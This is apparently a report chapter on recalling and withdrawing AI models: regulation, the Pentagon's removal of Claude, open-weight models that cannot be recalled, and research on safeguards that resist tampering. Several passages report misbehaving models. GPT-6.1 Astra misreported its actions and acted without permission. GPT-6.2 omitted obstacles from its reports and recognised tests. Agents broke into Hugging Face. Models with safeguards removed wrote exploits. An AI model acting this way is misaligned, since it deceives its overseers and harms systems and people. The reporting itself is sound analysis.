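The EU's AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure aimed at returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. As with consumer goods, a withdrawal only stops supply. The distinction matters when a customer runs the software on its own machines, but with a hosted model, shutting off the server ends both supply and use.

Taken literally, the definition of recall covers only systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as someone talking to GPT-4o at home. This exclusion hardly matters for a hosted model, because the developer can disable it for households and businesses with the same action.

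The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can then ask the provider to comply with the AI Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, more than a year after GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT.

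The Act gives national authorities a more direct power over AI systems, the finished products built from models. If a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, an authority can order its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, must also take these steps without being ordered to. But in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems from August of that year to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Bans on a few practices, including some kinds of harmful manipulation, have applied since February 2025.

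No American state has given an agency comparable power to recall an AI model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. An earlier California bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

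State attorneys general can still ask a court to stop a company from breaking consumer protection law, and a judge could in principle order it to stop offering a model. This route is slower and less certain than a regulator's order. A closer federal precedent came in 2021, when the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. That settlement concerned privacy, and a company with far more users and lawyers would probably resist more strongly.

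### GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped before release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model had been due in October and was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and more likely to proceed without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

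No user had to give anything up, because nobody outside OpenAI depended on the model. GPT-6 Astra remained available. OpenAI lost some sales and some of the money it had spent on training, but it did not have to trace faulty code or repair customers' files. The decision fits the promise it made after the GPT-4o rollback, when it listed deception among the problems that could block a release. This time OpenAI acted on the results of its testers, whom it had overruled in April 2025.

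It was still a private decision, made to a standard the company had set for itself. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but called for independent oversight of such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd to debate the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair in principle, but AI models are harder to test than brakes because some can recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

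A model can also do harm while it is withheld from the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an OpenAI test. The week before it announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused training its most advanced models until it was confident it had better safeguards.

News reports differed over whether OpenAI was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra or abandoning it. OpenAI released its next Astra model, GPT-6.2, seven weeks later. Mowshowitz's review quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

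## AI built into institutions: the Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense took a little over seven months to stop using Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. The removal resulted from a contract dispute and was not a safety recall. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and objected to a supplier restricting a critical tool (statement quoted in Fortune, 2026). The case is relevant to recalls only because it shows how hard it is to remove a model from an institution that relies on it; by comparison, OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in about a day.

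### From the order to the last use

In November 2024 Anthropic, the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services agreed to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. By March 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Claude mainly sorted and summarised large numbers of intelligence reports. It also ran inside Maven, Palantir's platform for military intelligence.

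Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on February 27 that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had used only for foreign companies. President Trump told the rest of the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to do the same (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the U.S. military used Claude in that war.

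| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announces the designation and a six-month phase-out, ending August 27 |
| March 6 | The Pentagon's chief information officer allows 180 days, ending September 2 |
| April 2 | A second memo restarts the 180 days, which now end on September 29 |
| May 21 | The Air Force issues its own order |
| July 9 | The Air Force's research laboratory tells contractors to finish by September 1 |
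| September 10 | Under Secretary Emil Michael puts the share of classified work moved at about 90% |
| October 5 | A Pentagon official states that the department has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes the memos behind the shifting deadlines. Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish account of a BBC investigation, notes that nobody has explained why the removal ran more than a month past Hegseth's August deadline. The shifting deadlines explain most of this apparent delay, since October 5 is only six days after the September deadline. The last use may also have come before the announcement.

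Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven. Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, told reporters on September 10 that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, has the fullest account. The BBC's sources, former defence officials and contractors who mostly spoke anonymously, said Claude was in use until late September, including for operations against Iran. Genbeta reports that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after the August deadline.

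Both accounts could be partly right if the main Maven work moved early and some units kept older tools that used Claude, but only usage records could settle the matter. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to make the switch sound easy, while contractors who had built their work around Claude had reason to stress how much the military needed it.

Michael's 90% is also hard to interpret, because he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. If the figure is roughly right, the first nine-tenths of the removal took 195 days, or about 22 days per tenth, and the last tenth took at most 25 days. In that case, the removal had no long tail like that of the Takata recalls.

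### What slowed the removal

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, for its article *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that swapping one model for another was simple. The full removal took longer, because staff had to disconnect Claude separately from each tool that used it, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a network takes months.

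The Pentagon also had no second model ready. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted a defence official in February admitting that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected it would take more than a month just to begin moving the work that supported operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that officials were still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June.

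Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026). The Pentagon finished in about half that time. Either his estimate was too high for this case or officials shortened the reviews, which would have made the switch somewhat less secure.

Contractors had trouble finding where they used Claude, whereas carmakers knew which models had left the factory with Takata inflators. A company may buy software from a supplier that rents an AI model from someone else, and the software may not show which model is answering. Breaking Defense pointed out that even making an accurate inventory could be complex. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, gave Reuters a harder example: a contractor may struggle to show that its software contains no open-source code written by Anthropic (Alper (2026),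 in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*).

Orders also moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force took seven weeks to turn the April memo into an order of less than a page. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on July 9, which was 132 days after Hegseth's announcement. The contractors then had 54 days left to find and remove everything, although some had heard earlier.

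Some Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that they considered Claude better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up (The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026)). Their attachment was more practical than that of the people who had protested over GPT-4o, but it also worked against withdrawal.

Like the doctors who left working heart leads in place, the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed for the possibility that removal would do more harm than good. In a March memo, she told units to deal first with the most critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, but let them apply to keep Claude beyond the deadline if it directly supported national security operations and they had "no viable alternative".

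### What made it possible

The most important condition was that other companies sold similar products. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. By September, Maven users had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Smaller companies benefited too. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) described generals telephoning start-ups they had previously ignored, including one with 19 employees.

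The Pentagon could afford to pay for both Claude and its replacements while engineers moved the work across. It spends roughly $1 trillion a year, and Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million. A small hospital or town council might not be able to pay for both.

Hegseth could also give orders. Unlike a driver who ignores a recall letter, an officer who ignores the defense secretary risks their career, and a contractor risks its contracts. The courts left this authority largely intact. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California struck down the wider campaign against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law.

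Claude was also less deeply built in than the dispute might suggest. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent acting by itself, and it could not fire a weapon. By removing it, the Pentagon lost a fast way to read documents but kept the documents, the databases and the analysts. An AI agent would be much harder to remove if it had run supply depots for years and the staff who used to run them had moved to other jobs.

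### What the military lost

Michael said the change had "been great" and that military users of Maven liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He was defending his own policy, and a comparison with a newer rival doesn't show how Claude's own latest version would have done. Still, AI models improve so quickly that a replacement chosen six months later may well be better than the model it replaces, which is rarely true of a boiler or a heart lead.

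Other evidence suggests some loss, at least for a time. In June parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, lost access to Anthropic's model Mythos 5 because of the dispute (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Kahn worried about a problem that wouldn't show up in a count of migrated systems. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and experienced users learn where to look for them. After a switch, they may keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the new model's, such as a bad summary of an intelligence report.

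The one mistake Michael conceded was that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He thought this would have been wrong even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. In March he had said that discovering this reliance was a shock (Ma, 2026). He had also said that Anthropic became "deeply embedded" because other AI companies sent fewer engineers to work alongside military users (Fortune, 2026). He now wanted several suppliers on identical terms.

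Using several models makes it easier to withdraw any one of them. But the dispute gave military customers a reason to resist a developer's power to withdraw a model. The appeals court's majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). An institution that cannot tolerate an interruption will want to stop the developer from switching the model off, even for safety reasons, either through a contract or by keeping a copy on its own machines.

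### Huawei and ZTE in telephone networks

The United States has had far more trouble removing Chinese equipment from its telephone networks. American officials feared that China could use hardware from Huawei and ZTE to spy on calls or disrupt them, which both companies denied. A March 2020 law set up a programme, widely known as "rip and replace", to reimburse small carriers for removing the equipment. Many of these carriers served rural areas and had bought it because it was cheap.

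Congress provided $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, approved 126 applications with reasonable costs of $4.98 billion, or about $40 million each, so in 2022 it could promise carriers only about 40% of their approved costs. Each carrier was supposed to finish within a year of its first payment, but the FCC repeatedly granted six-month extensions, citing the lack of money, shortages of parts and workers, and winters when crews could not climb towers.

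By the middle of 2024, only a small minority of the carriers had finished. That May, the FCC told Congress that nearly 40% of them could not finish without more money, and some warned that they might have to shut down their networks. A shutdown would have left customers with no other signal unable to make emergency calls, all to remove a risk of spying. Congress supplied the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, more than four years after the law passed, and many carriers were still at work the following year.

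Engineers can load a new AI model onto an existing server, but someone has to drive to each mast to replace an old radio. The Pentagon also had more money and a direct chain of command, while the carriers were private companies waiting for Congress. Either difference could explain much of the gap, so the comparison doesn't show how much easier software is to replace. It does suggest that an order to remove something from infrastructure achieves little until someone pays for the replacement.

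### Replacing a supplier and giving up a technology

The Pentagon stopped using Claude but kept using other AI, if anything more than before. Vincent spoke to an official who refused to see any work that staff had not run through AI at least once. The removal is therefore little evidence of what would happen if a fault affected every available model, or if a government decided some work was too dangerous to hand to AI at all.

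Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their institutions through many small, sensible decisions to rely on AI, without any AI system seizing power.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers cannot ignore them entirely.
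2. AI will become able to do more and more of this work, often better or more cheaply.
3. Competition will push firms and states to use it. Those that hold back will lose customers, or wars, to those that don't.
4. As institutions need people less, people will lose the leverage that their work gave them. Votes and purchases will count for less too, because people will understand less of what is going on and earn a smaller share of income.
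5. Losses in one area will feed losses in another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, for example, and the laws can then favour further automation.
6. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process, even if most of them want to.

The claim about reversal depends mainly on competition and lost skills. A country that gave up AI alone would fall behind the others, and once the people who used to do the work had retired, no one could simply take it back. Stopping would then do so much damage that nobody with the power to stop would choose to.

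Removing AI is more disruptive when an institution has lost the ability to work without it. In a hypothetical insurance office, 100 people used to handle 100 claims each a month. Now 20 people and an AI model handle the same 10,000 claims. If the office changes models and works at half speed for a month, it falls 5,000 claims behind. If it has to work without AI, the remaining staff can handle only 2,000 claims a month. Hiring and training five people a month, the office would need 16 months to get back to 100 staff. By then the backlog would have reached 68,000 claims, almost 14 times the backlog from changing models.

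That calculation assumes trained staff are available to hire. If every insurer needed them in the same month, the recovery would take much longer. So a single firm's dependence can look manageable even though the whole industry could not stop at the same time.

The Pentagon's experience gives the argument some support. Officials kept using Claude through a war after declaring it a security risk, and when Anthropic refused their terms, competitors took over the work. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day, using AI for analysis that had once taken days. No commander would happily give up that speed while an enemy still had it.

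The evidence for the later steps is much weaker. Analysts still worked alongside Claude, elected politicians still controlled the Pentagon, and a single order from the defense secretary ended a relationship that many of his own staff wanted to keep. The argument also holds only if AI replaces most human work, rather than just speeding it up, and governments fail to coordinate. Governments did coordinate over CFCs, but industry could then offer substitutes. In a general withdrawal from AI, the only substitute would be human labour, and each government would be tempted to let the others withdraw first.

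In July 2024 many organisations suddenly lost the use of their computers and had nothing to replace them with. A faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start up to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. These organisations recovered within days or weeks because the outage was brief and their staff still knew how to do their jobs.

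Keeping several AI suppliers protects against such a failure only if their faults are unrelated. Suppose an institution can use any of three models, and each has a 5% chance of needing urgent withdrawal in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. A 1% chance of a fault that all three share raises the risk to about one in 100. Shared faults are plausible because AI companies use similar training methods and sometimes train on the output of one another's models.

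### Plans for leaving a supplier

Some financial regulators require firms to plan for leaving a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms that buy computer services for critical or important functions. They must document an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and show how the firm would move its data and work to another supplier or bring them in-house without disrupting its business or harming its customers. Contracts must also oblige the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period.

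A bank that uses a hosted AI model to decide on loans would generally fall under these rules. They address several of the Pentagon's problems by requiring a firm to keep a register of its technology contracts and consider whether it relies too heavily on one provider. British regulators separately ask banks to plan for a "stressed exit", in which the supplier has failed and will not help. This is closer to an emergency withdrawal than a move at the end of a contract is.

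Since September 2025, another EU law, the Data Act, has limited how far cloud companies can keep customers from leaving. Customers have to give at most two months' notice, and the move should normally take no more than 30 days after that. From January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. These rules help a firm move its data, but they don't help it carry over what its employees have learned about where a particular model tends to go wrong.

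There is little public evidence that exit plans work. The rules are recent, and a successful test in a quiet month is weak evidence of how a plan would work in a crisis, when hundreds of banks might want the same replacement. Even a move planned years ahead can fail. In April 2018, on a date it had chosen itself, the British bank TSB moved about five million customers from its former owner's computer system to a new one. Up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts, some for weeks, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million.

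None of these rules specifically requires a firm to show that it could work without AI. A rule that did would have to make firms keep some people in practice, which costs money every year and looks wasteful until it is needed. The US Navy has accepted that cost on a small scale. Its academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellite navigation became reliable, but it brought back brief lessons in 2015, partly for fear that an enemy might jam or hack the signal.

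## AI that anyone can download: open-weight models after release

The Pentagon had trouble finding every place where it used Claude, but Anthropic and its cloud suppliers held all the copies of the model. Nobody knows who holds copies of an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and pass them on. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, wrote in a 2024 report that developers of such models "cannot rescind access to the weights". They can take down their download page, but every existing copy will keep working.

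### How copies spread

A set of weights is an ordinary computer file, and its size is easy to work out:

file size = number of weights × bytes per weight

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 1.07 billion weights. At four bytes each, they take up 4.3 gigabytes, so they fit on a cheap memory stick. The largest open-weight language models are more than a hundred times bigger and need costly hardware to run, but a company or university can still copy one in a day.

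Most people get models from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the site's records, covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two of OpenAI's releases. OpenAI could roll back its flattering update to GPT-4o. It could not take back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. (The number of people is certainly smaller, because automated systems fetch the same file again and again.)

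Other people then post copies, called mirrors, elsewhere. Meta tried to stop this with copyright notices when unofficial copies of its Llama model appeared. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the company gave up as the copies multiplied and the people hosting them began to contest the notices.

Peer-to-peer sharing has no central server to shut down, because each person who downloads a file also supplies pieces of it to others. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model this way in 2023. AI-Radar, a trade site, has described a newer tool that shares publicly released weights by default and lets users recirculate models that Hugging Face has removed.

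Derived models are even harder to trace. Programmers train a model further on new data (fine-tuning), compress it or merge it with others, and publish the result under a new name. The new file doesn't match the original, so a search for exact copies misses it. If the original has a fault, its developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that one flawed model can cause related failures in many products built on it.

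Even near-perfect compliance would not be enough to recall a model's weights. Australia's compulsory air bag recall reached 99.9% of the affected cars. If 10,000 people held a model's weights and 99.9% of them deleted their copies, ten copies would remain. Ten unrepaired cars endanger the people who ride in them, but any one of the ten copies could be duplicated and spread worldwide again. StarLink maize dwindled because nobody planted it on purpose, whereas people deliberately copy a useful model.

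### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The American company Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, and Stability AI paid for the computing. The model's training images came from LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* disclosed that the dataset included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media (2024) put the total at more than 3,000 suspected items, a third of which outside organisations had confirmed. Earlier research had found people using open image generators to make new abuse images, some of them of real victims.

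LAION, the non-profit group behind the dataset, took it offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024. This could help future models, but it did not change existing ones. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, therefore wanted the models withdrawn as well, suggesting that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download" (Fortune, 2023).

Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that it was downloaded more than six million times in one month, the most of any image generator on the site. The model's page disappeared on August 29, 2024, after the magazine had asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model and received no direct answer.

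Hugging Face said it had not removed the model. Runway had, and called the removal a "planned deprecation" of old, unmaintained research work, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The timing suggests that the pressure mattered, but Runway did not mention the abuse images, so it is not certain that this was a safety withdrawal.

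The model remained easy to get. Civitai, another sharing site, still offered it along with hundreds of models derived from it, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Copies also went back up on Hugging Face. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is an archive copy whose main file is, according to its uploaders, "hash-identical" to Runway's. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code, so identical hashes indicate an exact copy. The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* by flishh describes another upload as a mirror of Runway's deleted page. Runway's decision to withdraw the model did not oblige anyone else to remove it, though Hugging Face could have deleted both copies from its own servers.

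Nobody has measured the takedown's effect. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, ending downloads can slow a model's spread but cannot reverse it. Software that automatically downloaded the model from Runway's page would have failed until someone changed the address. Some casual users may have moved to a newer model, but anyone who specifically wanted this one could still find it.

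### Bans that prompt more copying

A hosting site can remove a model without waiting for its developer, but users who expect a removal make copies first. In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would ban models designed to imitate real people, which users had used to make pornography without consent. It gave uploaders a short period before removal. 404 Media reported that users organised to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). Announcing a pushchair recall gets some of the pushchairs returned, whereas Civitai's announcement alerted users to which models they should copy and how soon.

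Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, measured how well such bans work. On eight sharing sites, they found 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertised uses that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. About 41% had mirrors on other sites. One archive listed 8,318 of the models, including roughly 1,000 (about 12%) that their original host sites had already banned. The definition of harm is broad. About three-quarters of the models produce sexual images, many of which may be legal, and more than a third infringe copyright or similar rights. The figures are therefore better evidence that banned models stay available than of how much damage they do.

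Stokel-Walker (2026) described a similar problem with language models in a November article for the news site Transformer. In early October, Hugging Face removed a model that its uploader had openly marketed for cyberattacks. But in July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, and many were still there in November, including several from the same uploader. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed that model and left others.

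Part of the reason may be its rules, which forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. A model that refuses nothing was not necessarily designed for either. A security analyst, for example, may need one that will discuss malware. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thought that free distribution still created obvious risks. Determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but a public website lets everyone else download a model with the safeguards already removed.

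### The argument for special caution

The argument for treating open release more cautiously than hosted release runs as follows.

1. Nobody can recover the copies, so a release lasts for as long as anyone wants the model.
2. A model's built-in safeguards do not last once strangers can alter it.
3. Some serious harms will come to light only after release, as they do with drugs.
4. A developer should therefore have stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model on its own servers.

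Hardly anyone disputes that downloaded copies are out of reach, but people disagree about how much control remains without them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban on a dangerous model would still achieve a good deal, because most people who want a model have to download it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from a company such as Amazon or Google, and American law can reach all of these. Ordinary businesses would not want to use an illegal product. Some criminals would still get it, but governments ban guns despite the same objection.

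This is fairly convincing for the largest models, which few people can run at home, but much less convincing for a model that fits on a memory stick. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach offshore companies, and hopes for cooperation with China. The value of a ban also depends on the kind of harm. Fraud and fake pornography grow with the number of people using a model, so a ban that removes most users removes much of the harm. But if one capable group could use a model to make a dangerous virus, a ban that stopped 99% of users might achieve very little.

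Models also go out of date. Comfy-Org calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 "several major generational upgrades behind" and keeps it partly for testing older software. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers speed this up by replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one. That should draw away ordinary users, but the old model keeps all its capabilities. A model that can exploit only the software flaws known in 2026 will become less dangerous as people install updates, whereas instructions for making a biological virus would work just as well in 2036.

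The claim that safeguards do not last has strong support. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that this protection is much easier to remove from open-weight models than from hosted ones. The report adds that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove it, but one skilled person can do so and publish the modified model. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which a leading open-weight model complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed. In separate tests, the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. An attacker can try many times, though people who keep their browsers up to date should be safe from most known flaws.

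Critics of restricting open weights reply that it would leave part of the problem in place, because hosted models have the same weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of both the open-weight Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could train on their own data. But the host of a model can close an abuser's account or stop offering fine-tuning, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do after release.

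NTIA noted a difficulty for any regulator, which is that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after the model was public. It nevertheless proposed to count only marginal risk, the risk that open release adds. A danger counts if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technology such as search engines, and greater than with open models already in circulation. Withholding a new model would not prevent harmful advice that last year's open models already give.

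Every release can pass this test while the total risk climbs. Suppose each new model makes some crime 5% easier than the last one did, and regulators regard 5% as negligible. After 20 releases, the crime is 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times as easy as at the start. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release. The comparison with hosted models also has to include monitoring, because a hosted model may be able to give a criminal the same help as an open one, but its developer has a chance of noticing.

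### Defenders and the July 2026 break-in

Restricting open-weight models would also limit their benefits. Researchers can examine their inner workings, hospitals can use them without sending patients' records elsewhere, and small companies can build on them cheaply. Security teams also have reason to want them, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading hosted models, which meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The models' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. The analysis took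 hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen passwords and keys in the log left the company's systems.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an attack. It said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance, but the teams would still have to send it sensitive data, and it could withdraw approval during a crisis.

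The case is good evidence that defenders need some capable model that nobody else can switch off, but weaker evidence that developers should publish every new one. GLM-5.2 was already available and capable enough, so delaying the release of its successors would not have hampered this investigation. Defenders would need newer open-weight models if attackers' models improved and the existing ones could no longer keep up.

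### Who has to prove what

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing project Drupal, thinks governments should normally let developers publish. In *Responsibility follows control* he would allow a government to block a release only if it had clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions was yes:

1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people already have?
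2. Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce that danger, and not merely shift access to another country or another channel?

By catastrophic harm Buytaert means mass deaths or something comparable, not fraud or ordinary abuse. Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have fallen well below this threshold, despite its part in the abuse of children. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that crossed it, though he expected one eventually. For lesser harms, he would give duties to whoever can still prevent them. Developers would be responsible for testing, hosting sites for recording where a model came from, product makers for what they permit the model to do, and users for deliberate misuse.

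In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. A developer would publish a model's weights only if it had credible evidence that it could reduce the risks effectively. If there was a credible threat of misuse, it would restrict access or withhold the weights.

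Both proposals would allow the release of a clearly safe model and block a clearly catastrophic one, provided that blocking it would help. They differ over a model whose dangers are still unknown, which Buytaert would let the developer publish and Özcan and colleagues would hold back. If evidence of harm usually arrives after release, most of the difficult decisions will involve such models. Buytaert's second question would also rule out a block whenever a foreign rival was about to publish something similar. However, nobody can prove that a model is safe in every possible use, so strictly requiring proof could become a permanent ban. Buytaert worries that only the largest companies could afford to meet such a requirement.

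Tse and colleagues turn the idea of tiers into three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights because even a maliciously altered version would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages or only to approved users, and in the red zone it suspends the release. They would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. This is a concession from Z.AI, whose business includes publishing weights. If a model turns out after release to belong in the red zone, they can offer only "ecosystem-level responses", meaning action by hosting sites, other companies and the public.

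### What developers can do before release

Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so Casper and colleagues think developers can at best make harmful changes harder. The best results so far come from filtering dangerous material, such as texts about biological weapons, out of the training data to keep the model from learning it. The UK AI Security Institute, working with Oxford University and the research group EleutherAI, found that this could be more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as safeguards added later, with little loss of performance elsewhere. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) ranks filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard yet, but calls protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem.

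Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also trained the model to be bad at the unwanted subject. Ordinary training adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce the model's prediction error, L, on the text it is supposed to learn. Glarou and Jaggi mixed in steps that increase the error on text it is not supposed to learn. In simplified form:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(wanted text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + η∇L(unwanted text)

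∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the step size. Medical research was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With suppression, a model with a billion weights needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered one as it did after filtering alone. Suppression can also make the model worse at other subjects, though this trade-off improved in larger models. The leading open-weight models have hundreds of times as many weights as this one, so the result may not hold for them.

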